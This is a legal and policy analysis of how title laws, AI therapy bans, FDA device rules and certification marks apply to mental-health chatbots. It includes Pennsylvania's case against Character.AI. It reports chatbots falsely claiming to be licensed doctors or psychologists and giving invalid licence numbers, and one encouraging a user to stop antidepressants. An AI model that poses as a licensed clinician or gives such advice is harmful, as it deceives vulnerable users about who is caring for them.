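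If Anna's maker renamed the app "Anna, your online coach", the title offence would probably no longer apply. The Belgian Commission of Psychologists says that no law limits who may do work such as mentally coaching athletes. Belgium does reserve psychotherapy for certain professions, but it is uncertain whether a company "practises" it by running a chatbot.

Australia's sections 113 and 116 apply more easily to a company, since both also cover false claims about someone else. But the words must still lead people to believe something about a person. If the app shows a photograph of "Anna Reed, psychologist", users could reasonably believe that a registered human is answering. If it says "Anna, the AI psychologist", the company can argue that nobody expects to find software on Ahpra's register. The offences are therefore weakest against a company that admits its product is software but uses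 the title, although users may still assume that the product meets a psychologist's standards.

A single false claim made in private can break the law. A court convicted one man in May 2018 over a title or word in an email, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Fake psychologist charged $40K in fines, costs*, so a claim in a private chat could presumably break it too. Prosecutors can also bring several charges against one person. Ahpra (2025) describes a woman in New South Wales who faced five charges of holding herself out as a psychologist and seven of claiming to be one, all under section 116.

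It is harder to prove that the companion company acted "knowingly or recklessly", because its model produced the false words, whereas those defendants wrote theirs themselves. Anna's maker chose the name, so a prosecutor would have little trouble proving knowledge. The companion company might not have known that its model would invent a registration, but it would struggle to claim this after a complaint, or after a published test like the one in which five sites' chatbots gave false licence numbers. The first false claim might therefore go unpunished, but it would make a second much riskier for the company.

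### California's AB 489

California's legislature wanted to settle this kind of doubt. According to the Assembly's analysis of the bill, it was unclear whether boards could enforce the existing title laws against AI programs or the companies behind them. Laws on unfair business practices and unlicensed medicine might already cover such conduct, according to the same analysis, but an explicit rule would be clearer for companies and regulators. The bill was sponsored by the California Medical Association and the trade union SEIU California, had no opposition on file, and passed the Assembly by 79 votes to none. Friedman would have noticed that both sponsors represent workers with whom AI might compete, but it is hard to think of a good argument for letting a chatbot pose as a nurse.

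The law is short, and the text published by the California Legislature has four main parts:

- **Existing title rules.** Every rule in the state's health professions code that forbids unlicensed people to use certain words now applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses those words.
- **Implied humans.** An AI system may not use a term, letter or phrase which implies that a licensed human is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments.
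- **Separate violations.** Each use of a prohibited term, letter or phrase counts as a separate violation.
- **Enforcement.** The licensing board for the profession concerned has jurisdiction. It can seek an injunction, and it keeps its other legal remedies.

The first part makes the company responsible for the words its system uses, which removes the Belgian difficulty of identifying the offender. But it doesn't divide responsibility between companies. Anna's maker might rent its language model from another firm, which wouldn't have chosen the name "Anna, your online psychologist". If the model invents a licence number during a chat, though, a board could argue that both companies are responsible, since one developed the system and the other deployed it.

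The ban on implying that a licensed human did the work does not include the words "knowingly or recklessly", so a board need not prove what the company knew. The ban also covers testing software, because it includes the words "reports" and "assessments". For example, if software wrote a school's report on a pupil and no psychologist was involved, ending the report with "Prepared by a licensed psychologist" would break the law even if every score were right.

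Both rules apply to an AI system's "advertising or functionality". Advertising includes Anna's name in an app store, and functionality presumably includes what a chatbot writes to its users. The companion company's compliant advertising would therefore not protect it.

A repeated fault could become expensive because each use counts as a separate violation. If the companion chatbot claimed a licence twice in each of 300 conversations, its maker would have committed 600 violations. AB 489 sets no fine of its own, so the penalty depends on the older rules and the board. Misuse of a title is typically a misdemeanour in California, and many boards can also issue citations and fines.

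The boards may not be ready for this work. They mostly deal with individual practitioners, and to catch a chatbot they would have to talk to it or wait for users to send them transcripts. Most boards told the legislature that the extra cost would be minor. The dental and pharmacy boards each expected to spend $56,000 a year, which would not pay for much software testing.

The California Board of Psychology's notice to the profession, *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the law more broadly than it is written. It includes "clinical terminology" among the things that could mislead a consumer, but a clinical term breaks the law only if it implies a licence or a licensed human. The notice is also inconsistent about who must comply, referring in one place to any person, business or organisation and in another to those the board regulates. The statute supports the first version.

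Much of the notice is about psychologists who use AI. They must identify AI-generated content, including treatment summaries and chat replies, and may not present it as their own. If they fail to check it, they may face allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice. The board can send cease-and-desist letters, issue citations or bring formal discipline. Formal discipline can end a psychologist's career, but a chatbot company has no licence, so the board would have to use its other powers against it.

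The law may not cover some borderline claims. "AI psychologist" doesn't imply a human, so a board would have to rely on the older rules about the word "psychologist". A picture of someone in a white coat is probably not a "term, letter, or phrase", whereas the Belgian and Australian offences cover more than words. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Epstein Becker Green thought that icons and a chatbot's conversational tone might cause trouble, and that labels such as "doctor-level" and "expert-backed" might become riskier. But "doctor-level" compares the product with a doctor without suggesting that one is present. It is mainly a claim that needs evidence, so a board that wanted to stop it would do better to ask for that evidence.

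A Delaware act of 2026 goes further on titles. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it forbids any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, to use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". The ban applies even when users know they are not talking to a human, so it should also cover "AI doctor". The act also prevents Delaware from licensing a nonhuman entity to practise medicine or nursing, which rules out the kind of licence for clinical AI that some scholars have proposed.

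### State bans on AI therapy

A rule that only protects a title leaves a chatbot free to do the same work under another name. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Their laws may differ, and "ban" may be too simple a word for some of them. The law firm Dechert describes the Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee laws as restricting AI from providing mental and behavioural health services, which makes them practice restrictions.

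In California, Anna's maker could probably comply with AB 489 by renaming the app "Anna, your AI wellbeing assistant" and making clear that no human is answering. Where the law forbids AI to provide therapy, a new name and a disclaimer would not help if the conversations stayed the same.

Regulators then have to decide which conversations count as therapy, a kind of definition that Senator Gijs had wanted to spare the Belgian courts from making. Cooley suggests separating general tips on managing stress from asking about symptoms, offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment. This works for clear cases, but a user may tell a chatbot about a bad day at work, then mention that she hasn't slept for a month, and a sensible reply would probably ask about her symptoms.

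If a ban covers only products sold as therapy, companies can avoid it by changing their marketing, and people will still ask general chatbots for help. A broader ban on any conversation that resembles therapy would also apply to ChatGPT, and its maker might respond by having it turn away distressed people, some of whom might be worse off with a refusal than with an imperfect reply.

Supporters of a ban can point to patients' difficulty in judging treatment and to documented failures, such as the chatbot characters that encouraged a user to come off antidepressants. But a ban on all software would apply equally to untested tools and to tools like Therabot, which did well in a randomised trial. Human therapists can meet a practice restriction by qualifying, while a complete ban gives software companies no equivalent route.

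Utah has taken a middle course by making an agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, under a state law that offers companies more flexible regulation if they operate on agreed terms. This lets the state observe a product in use before deciding on a general rule. But it depends on companies coming forward, and careless ones have less reason to do so.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

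Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026 over a "psychiatrist" character called Emilie. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that this was the state's first lawsuit against a chatbot's owner over the chatbot's medical content.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator found the character. He opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and got many results. He chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within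 my remit as a Doctor." It then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice, and registration in the United Kingdom. It claimed a Pennsylvania licence only when he asked, and the number it gave was not valid.

The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, a general law on doctors. The petition alleges that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character that "holds itself out" as a licensed doctor talk with the public. This would make the company the offender, much as under AB 489, but here the state is interpreting an existing law. Ryan Wesley Brown, a lawyer at Duane Morris, defends this approach in *No AI Law, No Problem*, arguing that state licensing and consumer protection laws likely apply to AI tools as they do to people.

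According to Cooley, the Act forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or present themselves as authorised to practise it, by title or otherwise. It therefore combines a practice restriction with title protection, and the state may need to prove a breach of only one. The Act also lets a court grant an injunction without proof of harm, which greatly helps the state because its main witness is an investigator who was never ill. Governor Shapiro's administration is seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues.

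Character.AI replies that its characters are fictional and that users create them for entertainment and role-play. The company says prominent disclaimers in every chat remind users that a character is not a real person and warn them not to rely on it for professional advice, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Dechert reports that the company also argues that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

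That argument would be stronger against a user seeking compensation, who might have to prove reliance. Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction and doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The disclaimers still matter to whether the character "held itself out" at all, because an actor who plays a doctor isn't practising medicine. But if someone with symptoms met the actor after the show and asked whether he was licensed, he would be expected to say no. In Emilie's case, the software said yes and gave a licence number.

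Cooley warns that disclaimers may even count against a company, because a regulator could use them to show that the company knew the law. In May 2026, the New York Senate passed a bill under which a chatbot operator could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. An amendment removed a provision that would have let users sue.

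Users have created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI, and nobody could read every conversation. That is a weaker defence in law than in practice, and the company could still run the same search as the investigator and remove the characters it finds. It could also train its model never to claim a licence, which seems feasible given Spotlight PA's results for the best-known chatbots.

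No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026. Even if Pennsylvania wins, the result may not automatically protect people who talk with a character that claims to be a psychologist, because the Board of Medicine brought the case under the law on doctors.

### Medical advice without a title

CBS News reported on a California lawsuit over advice ChatGPT gave a man about his mental health. The suit concerns the advice, not a title, so a title rule such as AB 489 may not help such a plaintiff.

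The plaintiff can draw on California's ban on the practice of medicine by corporations and other "artificial legal entities", which the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) cites. The state's attorney general has also advised that California law does not allow doctors to delegate the practice of medicine to AI. That advice mainly concerned health companies that use AI to make treatment decisions or override a clinician, so a court would have to extend it to a chatbot that talks directly with the public.

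OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to a medical handbook, which gives treatment advice to any reader and needs no licence. The comparison is weaker when ChatGPT asks a user about his symptoms and adapts its advice to his answers, as a clinician would. But if every tailored answer about health counted as practising medicine, much of what people find useful in general chatbots would be unlawful. A court may well look for a narrower rule, such as one based on whether the chatbot told the user to start or stop a particular treatment.

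### Free speech, user content and federal override

American companies can also argue that these laws violate federal law or the Constitution. Their free-speech argument is weakest against a rule like AB 489, because the Constitution gives little protection to false or misleading advertising. Stopping a company from selling Anna as a licensed human is similar to stopping a shop from selling glass as diamond.

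The argument is stronger for fiction. A rule against any chatbot saying "I am a doctor" would also cover a detective game with a doctor among the suspects. California's ban on implying a human provider mostly avoids this problem because it applies to care, advice, reports and assessments that the AI actually offers. Emilie is a harder case because the site presents the character as fiction, but the chatbot offered to assess a man's depression.

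Bans on AI therapy raise a different speech objection. Therapy is almost entirely talk, so a company can argue that the state is forbidding a conversation because of its subject. The state can answer that it is regulating treatment, as it does when it licenses human therapists, whose work is also talk. The company's best reply is probably that software, unlike a human, can't obtain a licence.

User-made characters raise another problem, as the Associated Press noted in its report for Newsday, because federal law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Character.AI could argue that a user, not the company, made Emilie a psychiatrist. But the user presumably didn't write the reply with the licence number, which the company's model generated during the investigator's chat. The protection was designed for sites that carry other people's words, so it fits poorly when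 the site's software writes the text.

The federal government may also try to override state laws on AI. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also asks for a proposed federal law, to be sent to Congress, that would override conflicting state laws. The order itself does not cancel any state law, and the law firm Cooley wrote in June 2026 that companies still had to comply with state AI laws.

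There is a reasonable case for one national rule. Apps are usually available in every state, so a small company offering mental health support would have to study seven therapy bans and the title rules in California and Delaware. A national rule could also protect people in states that have done nothing. But states have long licensed the health professions, and their boards already investigate impostors. If Congress cancelled the state rules before writing an adequate federal one, people would lose protection in the meantime. To reduce the differences between states without a national rule, the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a workgroup in May 2026 to draft model guidelines for state boards on AI tools in medicine.

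A federal override would threaten some of these laws more than others. Delaware's ban on titles for nonhuman entities and the seven therapy laws single out AI, so they are obvious targets. AB 489 also names AI, but it mostly extends rules that already apply to humans, and California could argue that it treats software no worse than an unlicensed person. Pennsylvania's case relies on a statute about doctors that doesn't mention AI, so Congress would have to write an unusually broad law to stop it.

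## Who may already call software a medical device, clinically proven or certified?

A company that avoids calling its chatbot a "psychologist" can still describe it as "FDA registered", "clinically proven" or "safety-certified". Medical-device regulators closely control a few such phrases. Companies can use most of the others without permission, and risk trouble only if an authority later shows that the claim misled people. The rules that apply depend largely on whether the product counts as a medical device, which the maker can strongly influence.

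### How "wellness" wording keeps a chatbot out of device law

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. This is called the "intended use" in American law and the "intended purpose" in EU law. In 2016 Congress excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease (quoted in FDA's *General Wellness*, 2026). The exclusion has no risk test, so a chatbot that fits it stays outside device law even if it handles a user's crisis badly.

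The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules even against some low-risk wellness products that mention a disease. A slogan can therefore change a product's legal status. Suppose a company is choosing between three slogans for the same chatbot. "Helps you manage stress" is safe, because the FDA's examples of wellness claims include claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress", as Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) notes. "Helps you live well with anxiety" names a condition, but the law firm Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, thinks the policy can cover it if the company doesn't promise a measurable clinical outcome. "Helps treat your anxiety disorder" makes the chatbot a medical device.

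The second slogan also depends on risk. According to Honigman, the product must not pierce the skin or sit inside the body, a condition chatbots easily meet, and it must not use a technology that could be risky without special controls. It is unsettled whether generative AI is such a technology, and the FDA's wellness guidance doesn't mention AI, as Moen (2026) points out in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*

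According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the psychologist Thomas Hull argued to the agency's advisers in November 2025 that generative wellness products can be low-risk under the existing policy. He works on Ash, Slingshot AI's app for people with stress or relationship problems, which repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, considered the distinction between wellness products and medical devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The test in which Wysa's consumer app changed the subject after a mention of suicide supports her view, since the user could have opened the app for help with stress.

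A disclaimer doesn't necessarily keep a product outside device law. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses health records that people upload to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product does not diagnose or screen for symptoms. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that a maker's account of intended use is not enough to avoid FDA regulation. This is right in principle, because the agency can also look at how a company designs, advertises and sells a product. But Stanford HAI told the agency that, in practice, chatbot makers have been avoiding regulation through wellness marketing and disclaimers.

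The research institute Data & Society would not rely on what developers call their products. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their label. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the FDA's approach threatens to cover many useful wellness apps. A rule based on how people use a product would be hard to apply to ChatGPT, because its maker can't control what people use it for. A rule based on the maker's claims is easier to apply, but it rewards vague claims. A company with no trial can promise that its chatbot eases stress, but a company with a good trial in people with depression can't sell its chatbot as a treatment for depression without FDA authorisation.

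Calling a product "clinical-grade" could undermine a claim that it is only a wellness product. The law firm McGuireWoods reads the 2026 guidance as allowing "wellness insights" but not any implication of clinical-grade accuracy, which would move a product into the device category. The firm also warns makers against claiming to outperform or replace an FDA-authorised device. This advice mainly concerns products that measure the body, such as wristbands, so it is less certain to apply to a chatbot that only talks. But a company that calls its chatbot "clinical-grade" in one advertisement and a wellness aid in another gives the FDA a reason to ask whether the chatbot is a medical device.

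### Registered, cleared and approved

A psychologist in Australia needs years of training and an exam to register, whereas an American device company registers by telling the FDA that it exists and which devices it sells. This is registration in Friedman's sense, a list that anyone may join. Because the public may not know this, a federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, provides that registration "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products". Anyone who uses a registration or its number to create an impression of official approval commits misbranding, the American offence of selling a device with false or inadequate labelling. An unexplained "FDA registered" on an app's page may be true, but it comes close to misbranding if it has no purpose there other than to suggest approval.

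"Cleared" and "approved" both mean that the FDA has reviewed the device, and "authorised" covers both of these and a third route, De Novo. The FDA clears a device if the company shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. This route, known as 510(k), may not require a new clinical trial. Approval is for the highest-risk devices, and the company must give reasonable assurance, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a category of device, and later products can seek clearance by comparison with the first.

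A company may not call a cleared device "approved", because a separate regulation treats that as misbranding too. Until 1997, American law also barred makers from mentioning FDA approval in labelling or advertising even when they had it, according to the FDA. Congress repealed the ban that year, so makers of approved devices can now advertise the approval.

At the November meeting, Zuckerman argued that clearance was the wrong route for AI mental health tools and that the FDA should require randomised trials under one of the other two routes. Equivalence to an older product seems a poor test for software that writes new replies, since two chatbots could look alike but respond very differently to someone in danger.

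### What the FDA has authorised

Moen, writing for the app maker veisund, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, none of them a generative-AI product for a mental-health condition. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, also reports that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026. So no company can lawfully advertise an "FDA-approved AI therapist" in the United States. GAO adds that two companies advertise an FDA designation for faster review, but this designation, like Wysa's, is not an authorisation.

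The FDA has authorised other psychiatric software. Moen lists four prescription programs cleared since 2024, none of which uses generative AI. The latest, Motivista, was cleared on 30 July 2026 for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, alongside care from a clinician. In 2020, the FDA authorised EndeavorRx, a program for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, through its De Novo pathway, creating a device category that some of the later programs used.

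In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who refuse therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers saw possible benefits, particularly in rural areas, and were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison in trials of such chatbots. The Therabot trial used one, so a similar trial might not satisfy them.

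They also wanted the label to state the device's intended purpose, the data behind it, how its maker had shown that it worked, and that the system is not a human therapist. A patient would learn much more from such a label than from the word "cleared". Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that once the FDA authorised an autonomous tool, its maker could use the authorisation to deflect blame when patients were harmed.

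The FDA's public list of devices is less useful to a customer than a register of psychologists. Someone who calls herself a psychologist and isn't on Ahpra's register is probably breaking the law. An app that isn't on the FDA's list may be a lawful wellness product, a device that needs no review, or an illegal one, and a customer can't tell which from the list. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for a public repository of cleared mental-health tools, so that people could tell them from those the agency merely tolerates. The FDA has planned guidance on clinical evidence for such tools but has set no date, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on generative-AI devices generally (FDA, 2026).

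### The Medicare pilot

Some companies may now offer unauthorised devices for depression and anxiety with the FDA's agreement. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can agree not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while doctors and clinics use a device within a new payment model of Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk and must be used alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas of medicine. The ordinary rules still apply outside the payment model.

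Two of the first four companies the FDA chose for its digital device pilot work in mental health, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic offers "Unpacked", in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone under a clinician's oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the sessions as scheduled 20-minute calls for Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. SonderMind offers a smartphone app for use alongside therapy or medication, but not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* describes Limbic's product as using generative AI, but does not describe SonderMind's that way.

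Participants have to collect data on how their devices perform, and the FDA expects them to register and list the devices and eventually seek authorisation. Limbic could therefore soon truthfully say that the FDA selected it, that Medicare pays for its sessions and that it is registered. Patients might reasonably conclude from this that the FDA had found the service effective, although the pilot is meant to help find that out. A careful advertisement would include the words "not FDA authorised".

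### CE marks and trust marks in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a device by the maker's intended purpose, which regulators read from the label, the instructions and the sales material. The regulation does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being, so Europe has much of the same wellness problem as the United States.

Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is broader than the ban on misusing an FDA registration. It forbids names, trademarks, pictures and other signs that may mislead users about a device's purpose, safety or performance. Makers may not claim functions the device doesn't have, give a false impression of treatment or diagnosis, leave out a likely risk, or suggest uses for which the device was never assessed. For example, a maker whose app is certified to monitor symptoms of depression may not name it "DepressionCure".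 This comes close to title protection for products, although a regulator must still show that the name could mislead.

Makers put the CE mark on a device to declare that it meets EU rules. Toys and kettles carry the same mark, so it has no specific meaning in psychology. Makers of the lowest-risk devices assess their own products. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a check by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for this work. The notified body's four-digit number then appears beside the mark. Some older apps can stay on sale until the end of 2028 based on their makers' self-assessment under the previous rules, if the makers applied for outside review in time. A clinic that sees "CE" without a number should therefore assume that only the company has checked the product.

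The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI systems but uses the same CE mark. It affects assessment software most directly, because tools that filter or evaluate job applicants are high-risk, and most of their makers may assess their own compliance. Makers that break their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 to recruitment tools and from August 2027 to AI in devices that need outside review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A wellness chatbot carries no CE mark for medical devices, and the Act doesn't class it as high-risk just because people talk to it about their problems.

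Consumer law covers wellness products as well as devices. A 2005 EU directive lists practices that are always unfair, so no one has to show that a particular customer was misled. A trader may not display a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation, or falsely claim that a public or private body has approved a product or that a product can cure an illness. An app maker in Belgium that copies a certifier's seal without permission therefore breaks the law, even if the app works well.

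The ban on unauthorised marks doesn't clearly cover a seal that a company designs and awards to itself. The EU has closed this gap for sustainability labels, which traders have been allowed to display since 27 September 2026 only if a public authority created the label or a certification scheme supports it. The EU has no equivalent rule for labels such as "safe AI".

### Australia's exclusion for mental health software

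Australia's medicines and devices regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), keeps a public register of therapeutic goods, separate from Ahpra's register of people. Companies generally can't supply or advertise a medical device that isn't on the TGA's register. They also need permission to claim in advertisements to the public that a product treats mental illness, one of a handful of subjects restricted in this way.

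These rules would stop many of the slogans in American app stores, but since 2021 the TGA has excluded some digital mental health tools from device regulation. An excluded tool, such as a CBT program, must follow established clinical guidelines and show users the references. These conditions are sensible for a program with prepared replies, but a generative chatbot could show the references and still depart from the guidelines.

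Exclusion also lifts the restrictions on advertising, because they apply only to therapeutic goods. The maker of an excluded app is still subject to Australia's general consumer law, under which a company can be penalised A$50 million or more for false claims about a product's benefits or approval. If the app offers what psychologists usually provide, the advertising rules in the National Law may also apply. A false claim that an app is "clinically proven" could therefore be a matter for the consumer regulator, Ahpra or the TGA, depending on what the app does.

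### "Clinically proven" under American consumer law

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising for almost any product, whether or not it is a medical device. Advertisers must have evidence before they make a claim. For health benefits the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which according to its 2022 guidance generally means randomised controlled trials in humans. A company that calls its product "clinically proven" is also making a claim about its evidence, so it must have at least the proof that the phrase implies. The research must also match the advertised product and its intended users. An app maker that cites trials of CBT by human therapists would have trouble meeting this requirement, as would one that tested its chatbot on adults and sells it for teenagers.

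The FTC has applied this approach to AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop comparing its service with a real lawyer's unless it had evidence. "AI therapist" is a similar claim, and the FTC could challenge it without a law that reserves the word "therapist". But its case would be about performance, so a company with good enough evidence could keep making the comparison.

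In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the company had developed the tool on academic writing and that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. A company could make the same mistake with a tool that detects depression by testing it in a clinic and selling it to employers.

These cases came after customers had bought the products. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It can obtain an order, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC also has to show what the advertisement meant to reasonable customers, which is easier with "clinically proven" than with a term like "clinical-grade", which may count as puffery.

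### Who can own a seal

Under trademark law, a private body that runs a voluntary certification scheme can register its seal as a certification mark. In the United States, the owner must control how others use the mark, may not sell certified products of its own and may not refuse a product that meets the standard. If the owner breaks these rules, others can ask for the mark to be cancelled. The EU similarly bars the owner from supplying the kind of goods or services it certifies. These bans separate certifiers from sellers more completely than Belgium and Australia separate regulators from psychologists, since psychologists there help to regulate their own profession.

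A trademark's owner can sue a company that uses the mark without permission, but can't stop competitors from using ordinary words. A certifier might register "MindSafe" with a logo, but no trademark office should let it monopolise "safety-certified", because other certifiers need that phrase to describe their work. An app maker can therefore write "safety-certified" in plain type without using the trademark.

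Governments differ in how closely they examine certification standards. In the United States, applicants must file the standard with the trademark office, which doesn't judge whether it is demanding. In Australia, the competition and consumer regulator must approve the certification rules, and considers whether the assessors are competent and whether the rules would harm the public. This protects buyers somewhat better, although a lenient standard may still pass.

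The FTC has also pursued misleading seals. In 2017 it acted against Moonlight Slumber, a baby mattress maker that displayed a "Green Safety Shield" without disclosing that it had awarded the shield to itself. In 2014 it accused the certifier TRUSTe of letting companies keep its privacy seals in more than 1,000 cases without the yearly check it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000. An AI certifier could also fail to carry out the checks it promises.

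The table shows who controls five of the disputed phrases. Only the first two depend on a procedure that the law sets.

| Words | Who controls them | Where | Possible penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CE marked" | The maker declares conformity. Notified bodies check higher-risk devices, and national authorities police the mark. | EU | Removal from sale and national penalties. Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover once its high-risk rules apply. |
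| "FDA cleared" | The FDA, which reviews each device | United States | Seizure, an injunction or prosecution, with up to a year in prison for a first offence |
| "Clinically validated" | Nobody in advance. Consumer authorities can demand evidence, and device regulators can act if the product is a device. | EU, United States, Australia | In the US, usually an order, then over $50,000 per breach of it. In Australia, A$50 million or more. In the EU, national penalties. |
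| "Clinical-grade" | Nobody. The phrase may suggest to the FDA that a "wellness" product is really a device. | United States, with general consumer law elsewhere | As for "clinically validated", if an authority can show that the phrase misled people |
| "Safety-certified" | Nobody owns the words. A certifier controls only its own mark, and consumer authorities can act on false claims of approval. | EU, United States, Australia | A trademark suit for copying a mark, and consumer-law penalties for a false claim |

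## How does certifying a software version differ from registering a person?

A board that registers a psychologist assesses a person, who will still be the same person next year, whereas a certifier can assess only one version of an AI tool, meaning one fixed state of its model, instructions, filters and settings. The maker may replace that version within weeks, and the model's supplier may change the model without telling the maker. A certificate can therefore go out of date while the product's name, logo and seal stay the same. But a certifier can test software far more often, and in far more situations, than any board tests psychologists.

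### What an examination shows

Neither a psychology board nor a software certifier can test every situation. A board infers from a graduate's training that she will manage clients with problems the training didn't cover. This inference is usually sound for people, because someone who understands why a remark is dangerous will probably recognise it in other words. The same inference is riskier for a chatbot. Wysa's consumer app responded to a suicidal message at first and then changed the subject, so a certifier who had checked only the first reply would have passed the app.

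The FDA is considering an examination for generative AI medical devices, modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. It set out the idea in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the stages the FDA borrows from medicine, which include licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. A device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real cases without letting its answers affect anyone's care. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the agency's reasoning that nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet, and nobody could test a device that accepts any question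 so completely.

In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objected to the word "competency". The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks under the conditions of intended use, because a broader label implies a general, human-like ability. It represents companies whose products would be tested, but it has a point. A doctor who passes an exam has usually also learned when to refer a patient to someone else, whereas a model that passes may get the next question wrong and answer it just as fluently.

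After registering, a psychologist may forget her training, burn out or start drinking, and her register entry may look the same until somebody complains. Such changes usually take months or years, and colleagues sometimes notice them early, whereas a company can replace a chatbot's model overnight.

### What makes up a version

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot called Calma. A large AI company supplies the language model, a small firm turns it into a product, and the clinic sets it up. A certifier tests Calma in January and finds that it handles suicidal messages well. By March, any of the three businesses could have changed its part of the system so that Calma no longer handles those messages well.

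The supplier can retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. It can also store the weights less precisely to save money, or send some messages to a cheaper model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it affects what users see and the supplier doesn't disclose it.

The firm that makes Calma can rewrite Calma's standing instructions, change the documents it consults or adjust its crisis filter. A filter can matter as much as the model. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a separate safety layer on two models, in conversations where signs of risk emerged over several messages. Licensed psychologists judged the chatbots' responses to the risk appropriate in 28.3% of cases without the layer and 87.5% with it. The estimates are rough, with a range of 14% to 45% for the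 lower figure. But a firm that switched off such a layer to reduce false alarms could lose most of the safety performance a certifier had measured, even if the model stayed the same.

The clinic can turn off the alerts that tell its staff about a crisis, or add its own instructions. It can also offer Calma to teenagers although the certifier tested it for adults. In that case the software hasn't changed, but the test result doesn't apply to the teenagers using it.

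Behaviour also depends on how users reach the model. Most researchers test chatbots through an API, which lets one program use another, whereas the public uses an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kinds of conversation in both. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times more often in the app than through the API, although OpenAI offered that API version for evaluating the app's model. An earlier test of a model on its own may therefore be a poor guide to a product built on it. The testing described in the FDA's paper would cover "the final user-facing device, as configured". According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device's maker is responsible for this testing, not the model's supplier.

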